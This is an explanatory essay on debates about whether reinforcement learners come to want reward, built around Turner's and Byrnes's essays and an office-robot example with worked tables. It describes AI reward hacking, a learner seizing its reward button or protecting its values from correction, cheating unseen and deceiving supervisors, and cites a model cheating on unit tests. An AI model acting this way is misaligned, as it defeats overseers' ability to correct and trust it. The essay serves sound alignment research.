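Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms find the policy that collects the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table estimating the future reward from every situation the learner could be in, and repeatedly updates each estimate using those for the situations that can follow. Suppose the office robot discounts reward by a tenth for each step of delay. Binning a can at every step forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If a register 20 steps away would give a reward of 1,000 once, that reward is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. Once the estimates stop changing, the robot sets off for the register, although it has never been there.

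Turner gives the example of a person who crosses the world to take cocaine. Some proofs show that a learner will come to maximize reward, and he says that if they applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them into addiction. A learner that works from experience finds out only about the actions it tries, so the proofs require it to keep trying every action in every situation. A real machine that did this would soon destroy itself, so its builders will not let it. Turner concludes that the proofs do not apply "even in spirit".

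Byrnes added in the comments that a learner with foresight can decide against dropping an anvil on its own head without trying it first. The same ability lets it avoid cocaine, as Hibbard avoids methamphetamine, so it may keep the values it already has. Byrnes saw a risk in this, because the learner might protect its values before its programmers had finished correcting them.

Under this argument, learners are not guaranteed to pursue reward, but a robot can still learn to want reward without trying every action. The register in the example was 20 steps away, whereas a reward button may be on the wall beside the bin, where a clumsy robot could press it in its first hour. Turner accepts that credit assignment would then make the robot more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it.

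### Selecting for reward

Turner thinks we can't conclude that a learner will want reward just because training keeps whatever earns reward and changes whatever doesn't. The same reasoning would imply that people want inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they leave behind, because evolution selected for it. But people care about food, friends and children rather than fitness itself. Selecting for one thing also selects for everything that always goes with it. If a learner gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

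Christiano doubted the parallel with evolution. He wrote that people have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren and that he expected further selection to strengthen it. But few people try to have as many descendants as possible, so the parallel still shows that intense selection for something can produce minds that don't try to maximize it.

His more damaging objection is to the phrase "always goes with it". In a real office, the reward doesn't perfectly match the task. Suppose the person at the button presses it whenever a can disappears from sight. Kicking some cans under a cupboard is quicker than carrying them all to the bin, so a robot that does this gets more presses per hour.

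| What the robot wants | Presses per hour if the person sees the whole floor | Presses per hour if the cupboard hides cans |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin | 100 | 96 |
| The press | 100 | 100 |
| The reward signal | 100 | 100 |

When the person is careful, both tendencies earn the same number of presses, so selection favours neither. With the cupboard, robots that kick cans earn 100 presses for every 96 the tidy robots earn, so selection favours the can-kickers. Suppose each round of training multiplies each tendency's share by the presses it earns, and the tendency to work for presses starts at one part in a thousand. Its odds against the tidy tendency then grow by a factor of 100/96 per round, and the two shares are equal after about 170 rounds. If its share starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero. Turner's argument therefore requires the tendency to be absent at the start and hard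 for training to create, but Christiano thinks a network that understands the world well will have it.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that such gaps are normal. When people rate an AI's answers, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. A learner might avoid rare, dramatic temptations, as Byrnes suggested, but it can hardly avoid a small one that comes with every answer. Byrnes replied that other pressures, such as regularization (a penalty applied in training to keep a network simple), may outweigh a small advantage in reward. This is true, but it gives a designer no reason to expect the learner to value the task in particular.

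In the table, the robot that wants the press and the robot that wants the reward signal earn the same in both columns, a point neither side discussed. When the person is careless, selection favors abandoning the task, but it does not favor wanting the signal over wanting the press. The two robots would earn different amounts only under some further condition, such as a faulty wire.

A related objection is that researchers discard algorithms that don't produce high scores, so even if no learner tries to maximize reward, its builders are trying to build one that does. Turner agreed that the point deserved attention, but he guessed that this pressure was probably too weak to produce learners that care about reward. His original reply partly answers the objection, because an algorithm's scores on its test tasks can't distinguish a learner that values the tasks from one that values reward. The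 reply is weaker if researchers test the algorithm on a hundred tasks with different rewards. They would then be selecting for learners that quickly work out what is rewarded, and such a learner is closer to tracking reward itself.

### Why a tidy robot would leave the button alone

Turner also expects a learner to come to care about something that has gone with reward, such as rubbish in the bin, before it comes to care about reward. A clever learner at that stage can predict that pressing its own button would train it to care about updates, and that it would stop putting rubbish away. That future is bad by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading for the same reason, because they care about things like their dogs and don't want to stop caring about them.

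Everitt and colleagues had proved a version of this for ideal planners that judge the future by their current utility function and foresee how a change would affect them. Turner's argument depends on the same two conditions holding for a learner that nobody designed to meet them. It also depends on the learner developing in the right order, and he said he held that part of his model weakly.

In the comments he gave a simplified case. An agent has been trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it collects. It now faces a maze with a blueberry that would bring a reward of 100. If the agent understands its own training, it knows that reaching the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that collects fewer raspberries, so it avoids the maze and is never trained to seek blueberries.

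Jacob Cannell disagreed and thought this agent was oddly built. If it can predict how a future reward would change it, it can predict the reward too, and he saw no reason it wouldn't go and get it. He said he would bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of a game, would take the blueberry. Another commenter answered that predicting a reward is different from valuing it, since the agent acts on its value function. Cannell replied that in efficient planners the value function soon comes to reflect predicted rewards, because such algorithms also train it on plans the agent has only imagined. When the model predicts a large reward in the maze, the value function learns to rate the maze highly before the agent has entered it.

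So whether an agent comes to want a reward it knows about may depend on what its builder lets train the value function. If only rewards the agent has received can change it, the agent can know about the blueberry without wanting it, just as Byrnes says the thought of cocaine doesn't tempt him. If imagined rewards count too, knowing about a reward makes the agent want it, and the agent would have to refuse the blueberry before it had thought much about the maze. Turner conceded that he couldn't say how much foresight an agent would need to avoid the blueberry. But he pointed out that people recognized vices as habits that reinforce themselves long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

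A learner that loves raspberries might also take the blueberry to keep its love of raspberries. Byrnes argued that whether this makes sense depends on how the training works. If training continually adjusts one learner's desires, each blueberry strengthens the desire for blueberries, so the learner should avoid them. If training instead compares whole agents after each run and discards the low scorers, an agent that wants raspberries in the long run should collect whatever scores best. The office robot, like a person, learns in the first way.

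Quintin Pope, who worked out many of these ideas with Turner, remarked that even an AI that refused to press the button would probably want to control it, to stop people from changing its values. It would then be seeking power rather than reward. The difference may not matter to the person in the office, who loses the button either way, but the two robots would behave differently afterwards. The reward-seeking robot would press the button all day, while the one that values tidying might lock it in a drawer and go back to picking up rubbish.

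### People, pizza and the limits Turner set

Turner grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that machines might too. He expects generally intelligent learners to have some desire for reward, but a secondary one.

In a footnote, Turner supposes that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure stands in for reward, most people are reward optimizers about pizza by his own definition. Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's prediction error, so he could reject this conclusion, but the example still suggests a weakness in the definition. Someone may prefer the pleasure to the pizza and still refuse a pill that would give them the joys of parenthood but remove the child. Whether a learner counts as a reward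 optimizer then depends on the task, and a robot could prefer reward to one of its chores but not to another.

Turner also admits that training on many different tasks could favour a desire for reward. If a robot gets reward for solving mazes and for writing sonnets, mazes strengthen its maze habits and sonnets strengthen its sonnet habits, but both strengthen any habit of looking for reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. That doesn't remove the asymmetry, because training would still strengthen the desire for reward in every task.

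In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, though he still thought its main lessons apply more widely. Elsewhere he suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation goes into searching through possible futures while it acts. He has always made an exception for AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker that Ring and Orseau studied. He agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and wirehead forever, but he doesn't think real training leads towards anything like it.

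### Gwern on planners, and on planners inside other learners

The most persistent critic has been Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI. He argues that an agent that plans over reward aims at reward, and that Turner's scope note leaves out the agents that matter. His main example is AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When the search reaches the end of a game, it scores the ending by the real reward, a win or a loss. Otherwise, the network estimates the result. Gwern regards the network as a store of search results that avoids repeating work, and he says that with enough search, the true reward corrects any errors in the network.

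Turner disagrees about AlphaZero. He would call reward its target if most of its skill came from searching directly over reward. But its search relies on estimates from a network shaped by past rewards, and that network might rate positions by something that was only correlated with winning.

Gwern's evidence on this point is good. Go programs of this kind are rewarded only for winning, and they give up territory to make victory safer when they are ahead and take wild risks when they are behind. If they had come to value territory itself, which usually goes with winning, they would hold on to it. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program knows the rules exactly and can check each imagined ending against the real reward. The office robot has no final position to search to, and Byrnes's brain-like planner cannot apply its reward function to imagined futures. Gwern also says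 that enough search corrects the estimates, but like the proofs about trying every action, this describes a limit that a robot in an office will not reach.

His other argument applies even to model-free methods, where Turner's case is strongest. Such a method can train a network that itself contains a planner. Gwern describes two networks trained with REINFORCE to choose between two arms of a machine, only one of which pays well. The first network receives no input. It learns to pull the left arm, and if someone swaps the arms, it keeps pulling left until long retraining changes its choice. The second has a memory and receives the results of its past pulls. After training on many swaps, it responds to a new one by pulling the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switching, with no change to its weights.

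There can be a good reason to switch after exactly five failures. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, and that before any failure the odds are 500 to 1 against the arms having just swapped. An unrewarded pull is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Four failures in a row multiply the odds by 256, which isn't enough to make a swap more likely than not, but five multiply them by 1,024, which is. A network that switches after five failures behaves as if it had done this calculation, so training without an explicit model or plan can produce a network that reasons about where the reward is.

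Turner's essay left room for a training method that produces reward optimizers, but Gwern's case goes further by showing that a method that doesn't plan for reward can still produce a network that does. As Gwern points out, evolution doesn't plan either, yet people do. It is harder to say what the second network wants. Its whole task is to pull the arm that gives reward, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward, and Turner's definition depends on that choice. The example does show that a learner has reason to watch its reward signal only when it can see the signal and what earns reward keeps changing. A robot with a single fixed chore and no view of its own register meets neither condition.

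Gwern has also claimed more broadly that people and language models optimize reward. A commenter who had done research on dopamine defended the claim for people. He argued that people do pursue reward, but badly, and that cleverer people pursue it better. On his view, someone who refuses a machine that offers a lifetime of perfect experiences does so because the thought of abandoning their family makes them predict a feeling bad enough to outweigh everything else. This could be true, but the theory would explain accepting the machine equally well, so neither choice is evidence for it.

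### Whether the algorithm decides

Some participants have concluded that there is no general answer. Gwern wrote that a model-free method may learn something that pursues reward and a model-based method something that doesn't, depending on the environment, the amount of data and computing power, and how far training has run. Byrnes said that in Turner's place he would have written about a narrower class of model-based learners that includes people, and would have claimed only that such a learner won't necessarily try to maximize reward. Christiano pointed out that if the essay isn't about the kinds of learning that companies use, many of its lessons for AI safety need to be reconsidered.

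In a review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi ranked the essay among the best of its year because it argues against the view that trained agents maximize reward by definition. He later retracted the review, partly because he doubted his own knowledge of the algorithms, and then restored it with a clarification. He now thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and cites as a real case the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). He is unsure how deep or strategic such behaviour will become.

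Turner has changed his view less. In a retrospective he called the essay the most important he wrote in 2022 and wished he had put its points more plainly. He is now less committed to predicting which desires will form inside a trained network. He no longer expects the networks themselves to be agents with desires, and thinks the most influential AI systems will be language models that people surround with tools and supporting software. He still thinks the mistake of treating reward as the learner's goal is widespread. He describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, presented reward maximization as what reinforcement learning produces, and says Bengio was incredulous when he objected. A reader suggested that one of them might have meant the aim of the training and the other the aim of the trained agent, but Turner is fairly sure that Bengio meant the agent's.

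That distinction has held up better than the rest of the essay, and nobody in these exchanges refutes it. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the earlier paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected only that his paper already contained the point. In a later essay, Turner distinguished wanting reward for itself from wanting it as a means to something else.

### What carries over to a brain-like learner

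Turner's account of credit assignment fits the office robot well, since the robot's value function also changes according to what the robot is thinking about when reward arrives. The arithmetic of the policy-gradient rule does not carry over, because the small learner in that example had no estimate of reward, whereas a brain-like learner has a value function trained entirely to match its expectations to the reward it gets. Christiano pointed out that people train such learners to predict reward. The robot's value function may still rate plans in an unfamiliar situation by something else, but a designer can no longer argue that nothing in the robot tracks reward.

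The argument about exploration holds only if imagined rewards do not change the value function, a condition Cannell identified. Byrnes thinks the brain very nearly meets it. But an engineer who wanted the robot to learn faster would have an obvious reason to let imagined rewards change the value function.

The argument about refusal depends on the robot valuing the task when it first understands the button. The robot has little reason to in the office, because a can in the bin gets its value from the press. A visible press is as much a "historical correlate" of reward, in Turner's phrase, as rubbish in the bin is, so the robot could come to value presses themselves. Turner's answer to why the AI would seize the button assumes that it could only want the button for the updates. A robot that values presses might take the button without caring about its reward signal. It would not be a reward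 optimizer, because it would choose pressing a disconnected button over getting reward without a press.

Training on many chores makes this more likely. Suppose the person rewards the robot five times for each of five chores, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If we count only the value each thing could gain from its own pairings with reward, a single chore reaches at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, while the press, which follows every chore, reaches 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 0.93. Turner worried that reward might gain value from many tasks in this way, but a visible press gains it first.

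Turner's case against the reward signal as a goal therefore holds up better than his case against the button. Byrnes later reconciled his view with Turner's in a similar way. By Turner's refusal argument, a robot that loves presses and understands its own training would even have a reason to leave its reward register alone, because overwriting the register could teach it to stop caring about presses.

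## The 2025 recipe for making a learner want the button pressed

An office robot could come to want button presses without anyone intending it. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes asked how a programmer could cause this on purpose in a brain-like learner, and what the result would be useful for. Once the learner wants the button pressed, a person can give it any job by promising to press the button when the job is finished.

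Byrnes's most ambitious example starts with a bank account holding $100,000. The person tells the learner to make money, and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants can look for law-breaking and other tricks. The learner doesn't care about the person's wealth, but Byrnes expects it to work hard to get the button pressed. The person doesn't need to be good at supervising an AI, but does need competent professionals to check the books.

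He still calls this a terrible plan, because a learner that wants the button pressed has a motive to control whoever presses it. He wrote it down because he expects people to try it and wants to know how well it would work. The plan is also a useful test case because it gives a definite prediction about what a learner will want.

### What the recipe requires

The learner has to experience a few presses, each followed by reward. Byrnes calls these "hits", as with drugs, and the animal evidence supports the comparison at least to the extent that hits lead to wanting more. Telling the learner that the button exists isn't enough, just as hearing about cocaine hasn't made Byrnes want it. The recipe doesn't require the learner to earn these early presses, whereas the office robot's button was pressed only after it put a can in the bin.

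A reader pointed out that the comparison with drugs may understate the danger. Addicts usually become less capable as their addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do, whereas a learner rewarded for doing difficult things well becomes more capable with each reward.

The button's reward also has to outweigh any other source of reward. Some engineers add a curiosity drive, which rewards a learner for finding something new. Byrnes says to keep such rewards well below the button's, or to switch them off and reset the value function to zero before the first press. He doesn't expect this to ruin the learner's abilities. Resetting the value function would leave the world model unchanged, so the learner would still know how offices and bank accounts work. If the other rewards stay on, even small ones can add up to more than the button's. For example, if a press gives a reward of 1 and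 finding something new gives 0.2, a robot that can find six new things in the time it takes to get one press would get 1.2 from curiosity and only 1 from the button.

Another reader objected that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, and that a clever learner might likewise see its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and remove it. Byrnes answered that people want to stop because of their other drives, which compete with the drug, and that the recipe has already removed those drives from the learner. He compares the learner's state to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal, so nothing competes with a strong reward button introduced at that point.

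In 2022 Byrnes thought a strong wireheading drive was trivial to avoid, because a learner only needs to value one other thing. In the 2025 recipe, the programmer deliberately removes the other things the learner could value. This makes the recipe reliable, but it also makes the learner single-minded, with a desire for the press about as strong as a desire can be.

Byrnes also has moral qualms about this. He expects a brain-like AI to have a good claim to consciousness, and it would be cruel to addict a person to a drug and then offer a hit only in return for obedience. He doesn't know whether engineers could build the learner to be drawn to the button without suffering much when nobody presses it.

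The learner must also see each press, perhaps through a video feed. Researchers call the problem of getting a trained system to want what its reward function rewards "inner alignment". Byrnes thinks it is hard in general, but he calls the button case inner alignment on "easy mode" because a visible press comes just before every reward, which makes it easy for credit assignment to attach value to the press. A wish to be helpful, for example, has no single visible event like that.

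The button presses should start only after the learner has a good picture of the world, which it might get from watching videos in a closed training environment. A learner comes to want things it already has concepts for, so one that can't yet recognize people might come to value a patch of red on a screen. A learner that knows about people and buttons can want someone to press the button and start thinking about how to make that happen. But a learner that has watched enough videos may also know what a reward signal is, and could come to value that instead. The learner therefore needs to know a lot about the world but, preferably, little about itself.

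Finally, the person has to build a record of keeping promises to press the button. If the learner thinks a promise has a 90% chance of being kept, working for it is worth about nine tenths of a press. If half of the earlier promises were broken, it is worth about half a press. *Reward button alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where he says an AI might reasonably worry that the person will change their mind, raise the standard, or fail to notice that it has done its part.

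Words matter only at this last stage, after the hits have given the learner something to want. The learner can then find out from a promise how to get more.

### Why a few presses should be enough

Byrnes argues that the button may not have to be pressed millions of times. AlphaZero needed millions of rewards before it played Go well, but he sees this as a limitation of AlphaZero that other reinforcement learners need not share. People didn't need millions of attempts to reach the moon. They expected good things to follow from going there, such as status and secure jobs, and then worked out how to go.

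The reply depends on separating learning to want something from learning how to get it. AlphaZero's rewards have to teach it skill, because it starts out knowing only the rules of Go. A brain-like learner can pick up most of its skill by building a world model, which takes no button presses, so the presses only have to make one event attractive.

Under the robot's learning rule, the press needs few rewards to gain value. It reaches 90% of its final value after 4 rewards at a learning rate of 0.5, 22 at a rate of 0.1 and 230 at a rate of 0.01. If the programmer has also set every other value to zero, the press may not need to get anywhere near 90%, since a value of 0.05 would already make it the most attractive thing the learner knows. The absence of rival drives is therefore much of the reason a few presses are enough.

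A reader asked how this fits with animal training, which takes a lot of patience. Byrnes answered that trainers have to reward a dog for small steps towards a trick because the dog doesn't understand English. If it did, the trainer could promise it a treat for walking on its hind legs, and it would try. He expects a brain-like AI to understand English.

The animal experiments are weaker support for this half of the argument. They suggest that a handful of well-spaced rewards can make a cue attractive. But the recipe relies on planning, and a mouse that has learned to approach a light hasn't shown that it can plan an unfamiliar route to it. Byrnes's own evidence for such planning comes from people, who have spent years learning to want many things before they come to want a new one.

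### In view and out of sight

A numerical example shows the effect of seeing the press. Suppose the robot gets five rewards of 1, and before each it puts a can in the bin and then watches a person press the button. The learning rate is 0.5 again, but the rule now discounts for delay by multiplying the value of what comes next by 0.9. Each time, the value of the press moves halfway to 1, and the value of the can in the bin moves halfway to 0.9 times the value of the press. At the second reward, the press has a value of 0.5, so the can's value rises from 0 to half of 0.45, which is 0.225.

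Byrnes also describes a way to hide the button. After an AI sends an email, people pause it, at least some of the time, while they read and score the email. When they unpause the AI, the reward goes straight into its software. The AI doesn't see anyone press a button, smile or frown, so the reward seems to come from sending the email, as satisfaction comes from swallowing food when one is hungry. In the office example, the person could watch from behind one-way glass and trigger the reward the moment the can lands.

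| Reward | Press, in view | Can in the bin, press in view | Press, hidden | Can in the bin, press hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 4th | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.938 |
| 5th | 0.969 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.969 |

The hidden press gains no value because the robot never perceives it. The can going into the bin gains all the value instead, because it is now the last noticeable event before the reward.

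Suppose the person who had been pressing the button in plain view goes home. The robot bins another can, no press follows, and the can's value drops to 0.366. After a second can with no press, it drops to 0.183. The press keeps its value of 0.969 because the robot hasn't yet seen a press go unrewarded.

If the rewards stop in the hidden version, the can's value also halves each time, to 0.484 and then 0.242. A long test without rewards therefore can't distinguish the two robots, but their first choices can if each robot knows beforehand that nobody will reward it again. The robot that watched the presses can predict that no press will follow the can, so it has little reason to pursue it, though the stored value of 0.731 may still lead it to pursue one or two. The other robot never expected anything to follow the can, so its plan doesn't change.

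Byrnes makes the same contrast with two stories about people. If a machine hands out a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead, a person comes to want the cookies. If they can open the machine, they take the cookies and forget about clouds. But if someone behind a one-way mirror secretly uses a brain implant to reward a person for looking at wispy clouds, that person comes to like looking at them. Byrnes thinks they wouldn't stop liking it as soon as the experimenter came out and explained the implant, though he isn't sure about the longer run.

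The robot's learning rule supports the doubt about the longer run, because under that rule an early preference for the task doesn't last if the button later comes into view. If the robot that learned with the press hidden sees the next five presses, the press ends up with a value of 0.969 and the can 0.762, almost the same as for the robot that saw the presses from the start. This calculation treats the can and the press as separate moments. If the robot still had the can in mind when it saw the press, blocking would slow the change. A robot that foresaw the change might also refuse to watch, as Turner's argument about refusal suggests. Otherwise, the person has to keep hiding the press for as long as they want the robot to prefer the task.

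A reader of *Reward button alignment* questioned whether the robot that does see the press would endorse only the presses if it became clever enough to reflect on its values. It might also endorse the many things it had come to value as signs that a press was coming, such as the can, with its value of 0.731. Byrnes's answer about other red buttons applies here too, since continued learning would reduce the value of anything that stopped leading to a press, but only while the learner lets the learning continue.

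The discount is also a problem for the billion-dollar promise. If a step lasts a day, a press one year away has a value of 0.9³⁶⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no learner would work for that. Byrnes answers this in the discussion under another of his essays, *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He argues that people can picture an outcome decades away and find it attractive now, whatever the delays in their past rewards. His ten-year-old has a career plan that covers thirty years, three times the child's age. The example shows that long plans can motivate, but a child with a career plan also gets approval from parents and admiration from friends within the week. The recipe removes such rewards, so it relies heavily on a distant press being attractive in itself.

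### Wanting the press without wanting the reward

Byrnes denies that his recipe produces a learner that wants its reward signal, even though every reward the robot gets passes through that signal. He thinks the name "reward button" may have confused people, and that "big red button" might have been clearer.

Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a particular red button in a bunker. Because the AI dislikes the press itself rather than its effects, the button doesn't have to be connected to anything and could be made of Play-Doh. The same is true for an AI that wants the button pressed.

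Byrnes thinks the passage is dated, since few people now talk about simply giving an AI a final goal. Bostrom's AI would care about the Play-Doh button forever, whereas the office robot, as a brain-like learner, would lose interest after a few presses if the button stopped delivering reward. The robot wants the press itself, but it needs the reward to keep wanting it.

Byrnes thinks a learner built by his recipe would probably not also want the reward signal, though he says the matter is complicated and he can't rule it out. Predicting what the learner will do if it traces the wire from the button to its own register is harder, because it then has a new concept that it could come to value.

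### How Byrnes and Turner can both be right

A reader who compared *Reward button alignment* with Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* found that they describe opposite outcomes. Turner's robot comes to care about rubbish and leaves the button alone, while Byrnes's cares about the button and tolerates the rubbish. The reader likened Turner's robot to someone who writes books for pleasure and Byrnes's to someone who writes them for money. The second writer would rather have the money without writing the book, so the first is the safer employee.

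Byrnes dislikes the usual contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation and prefers to ask what someone wants for itself and what they want as a means. He agrees with the reader that his recipe deliberately makes following instructions a means to getting the button pressed, and that a learner that wanted to follow instructions for their own sake would be far better.

The essays differ partly because their writers had different learning algorithms in mind, and partly because they make different claims. Turner denies that a learner will inevitably want the button pressed. Byrnes says that a programmer who wants this outcome can get it by following the instructions. Byrnes thinks both claims are correct, and he gives the hidden button as his own example of a set-up in which the learner doesn't come to want the press.

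The two claims are logically compatible, but they leave open the most common case, where nobody follows any instructions. Somebody puts a button on the wall because it is convenient, and doesn't think about whether the robot can see it. By Byrnes's account of credit assignment, the press should gain the most value when it is visible, reliable and the last thing before the reward. An ordinary office would meet several of his conditions by accident, so he is committed to more than the claim that the outcome can be arranged. Turner's outcome also needs some arranging, since someone has to keep the button away from the AI until it understands what a press would do.

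Only the condition about rival drives would go unmet in an ordinary office. A robot already trained to enjoy tidiness, company or discovery would have those desires before its first press. It would probably gain a desire for the press and keep the others, and the strength of each desire would then matter more than which came first.

Both writers would prefer a learner that wants the task. Byrnes also expects an AI of human ability to understand its own values and to want to keep them, as Turner's refusal argument requires. But he thinks giving it good values in the first place is harder than Turner supposes, even with the button hidden.

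### Seeming to do the task

The difficulty already exists when the button is in view. Byrnes considers asking a learner that wants the button pressed for a better way of making AI safe, and promising to press it if the plan convinces him. The learner can then earn the press with a plan that is convincing but unsound. Experts disagree about which safety plans would work, and outsiders can hardly judge between them. Byrnes also considers having one copy of the learner propose a plan and another attack it. He finds the idea interesting, but the press would still go to the more persuasive copy.

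In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that this problem remains even if someone hides the button so that the learner comes to value whatever it was doing when the reward arrived. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what an outsider could observe, such as the learner's actions or the state of the room. A person behind one-way glass supplies this kind of reward. Someone who punishes lying can punish only the lies they notice, so punishing lying amounts to punishing getting caught. Over many rewards, he argues, the learner comes to value the appearance of good work and to dislike only the misconduct that people detect.

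This could happen inside one robot with the careless person from Christiano's objection, who can't see under the cupboard. Suppose the person stays hidden and rewards the robot whenever the floor looks clear. At the first reward, there is a can in the bin and the floor looks clear, so each of these gains a value of 0.5. Together they now predict the full reward of 1, so binning more cans properly doesn't change either value. Then the robot accidentally knocks a can under the cupboard, the floor looks clear, and the person rewards it. Only the look of the floor could have predicted this reward, so the value of a clear-looking floor rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When the robot next bins a can properly, the two values add up to 1.25, which is more than the reward, so each falls by 0.125.

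| Cans under the cupboard, each followed by one in the bin | Value of a can in the bin | Value of a floor that looks clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.789 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each hidden can removes a quarter of the value the robot still assigns to a can in the bin. Honest work in between doesn't restore that value, because the robot already expects the reward it gets. Eight hidden cans would have much the same effect even if the robot handled hundreds of others honestly in between. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would take about 45 hidden cans to remove nine tenths of the value, so slower learning delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

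One remedy is for the person to look under the cupboard. If they find half of the hidden cans and withhold the reward for those, the value of a can in the bin settles at 0.5 on average instead of sinking towards zero. This works only if the robot can't tell which hidden cans the person will find. Once it learns that the person checks the cupboard on Mondays, it splits hidden cans into two concepts, and the cans hidden on Tuesdays again take value away from the bin.

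Byrnes illustrates this with a prisoner. Suppose the guards catch him trying to escape several times and punish him harshly. Later a riot leaves the gate open, with a bus outside about to drive the other prisoners to safety. The punishments will have taught him which escape attempts fail, not that he should stay in his cell. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone gets better at telling good scones from bad ones, rather than concluding that good ones don't exist. Byrnes therefore thinks programmers should set traps for an AI to check what it wants, but shouldn't expect the traps to change what it wants.

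Byrnes argues that the robot won't settle on "put cans in the bin" just because it is a simpler rule than "put cans in the bin unless nobody will notice". He points out that game-playing programs readily learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. A preference for simplicity can decide between rules that predict reward equally well, but the two rules about cans don't.

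Current AI systems provide weak evidence about what a brain-like learner would value. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists unintended things these systems routinely do to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems. But they don't learn as a brain does, and they may use such tricks only because the tricks work, rather than because they value the score.

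Byrnes infers from the learner's small, unnoticed tricks that it would also welcome large ones, even secretly releasing a copy of itself to gather money and power. He compares the learner to a small child who enjoys climbing hills and sincerely says he would like to climb the highest mountain in the world, though he will get nowhere near it.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A child who likes hills may well be frightened on a mountain, and the robot in the table has learned only about clear floors. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that rewards cover a limited stretch of time, so a learner should want only the deceptions that bring reward within it, and that Byrnes had shown only what might happen. He also argued that AI assistants checking the learner's work needn't be perfect, as long as the learner can't exploit them systematically. In response, Byrnes softened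 parts of the essay and accepted that capable assistants might stop a learner from sliding gradually into worse deception, but he still expects it to want whatever it could be sure of getting away with.

### The optimist's replies

The essay condenses a much longer dialogue that Byrnes wrote earlier in 2025, in which he argued both sides as an optimist and a pessimist. When he started, he didn't know which side he would end up on. The pessimist wins, but some of the optimist's replies limit what the argument can establish.

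One reply is that something can keep its appeal even if reward doesn't always follow it. Byrnes still gets the urge to check his phone to see whether anyone liked his latest joke, though often nobody has. Tidying could likewise stay attractive to a robot whose supervisor makes mistakes, and a learner with several motives may behave well if the good ones are stronger. The pessimist answers with blocking, as in the table, but blocking requires a rival concept that predicts the reward better. Nothing predicts likes better than checking the phone, so that habit survives, but the robot's concept of the can in the bin has a rival in the clear floor.

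The optimist's best point is that "seeming to do the task" could mean two things to the learner. It could value the verdict that the person's present way of judging would give, or whatever verdict the person gives, even after the learner has tampered with the judging. Both predict every reward perfectly until the learner first tampers, so training can't determine which one it learns. A robot that valued the first would not manipulate the person, though it would still cheat by putting cans under the cupboard. The argument therefore supports a prediction of cheating more strongly than a prediction of manipulation.

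The optimist also hopes that a learner with good values would refuse the first step, as Turner argues. The pessimist replies that a learner can't learn what the rules are without sometimes breaking them. Flattery and convenient silence earn reward from the start of training, before the learner is clever enough to foresee where they lead. On this account, the learner never acquires good values early enough to refuse.

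Christiano had given a reason to expect a gap between honesty and successful deceit. Suppose someone breaks a vase while cleaning a house. Owning up gets a fair rating. A half-hearted cover-up gets a worse one, because the owner will probably notice. Only an elaborate deception, with an identical new vase and many supporting lies, does better than honesty. A learner that improves in small steps would have to get through failed lies to reach successful ones, and might never do so. The pessimist answers that many small omissions succeed. A cleaner who doesn't mention a scratch barely worth mentioning will usually get a slightly better rating than one who points it out.

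The two sides agree that the robot behind the glass might never think about getting caught. A person who gets caught usually sees a scowl before any punishment, and so learns to fear being noticed. The robot sees no scowl, because its reward or punishment arrives with no visible source. It might dislike the kinds of mess a person can see and feel nothing about the others. The two sides conclude that a learner which cares explicitly about people's verdicts is possible but avoidable. In their best case, the learner cares about those verdicts without knowing it, which they think is still very bad. In the last line, the optimist complains that the pessimist has stopped thinking too soon.

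The complaint has some force, because people learn from rewards too, and many of them put the can in the bin when nobody is looking. Byrnes thinks this is because some human reward depends on thoughts as well as actions. He believes the instincts behind guilt, pride and a concern for norms respond to what a person is thinking, so a theft can feel bad even if nobody finds out. He admits he hasn't yet explained in detail how such rewards escape his argument. A reader asked why a learner couldn't also learn to fake the thoughts that earn the reward, and Byrnes partly agreed. He had already conceded that curiosity, which depends on what the learner already knows as well as what it does, gives no protection.

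## Whether further learning moves the goal from the button to the reward signal

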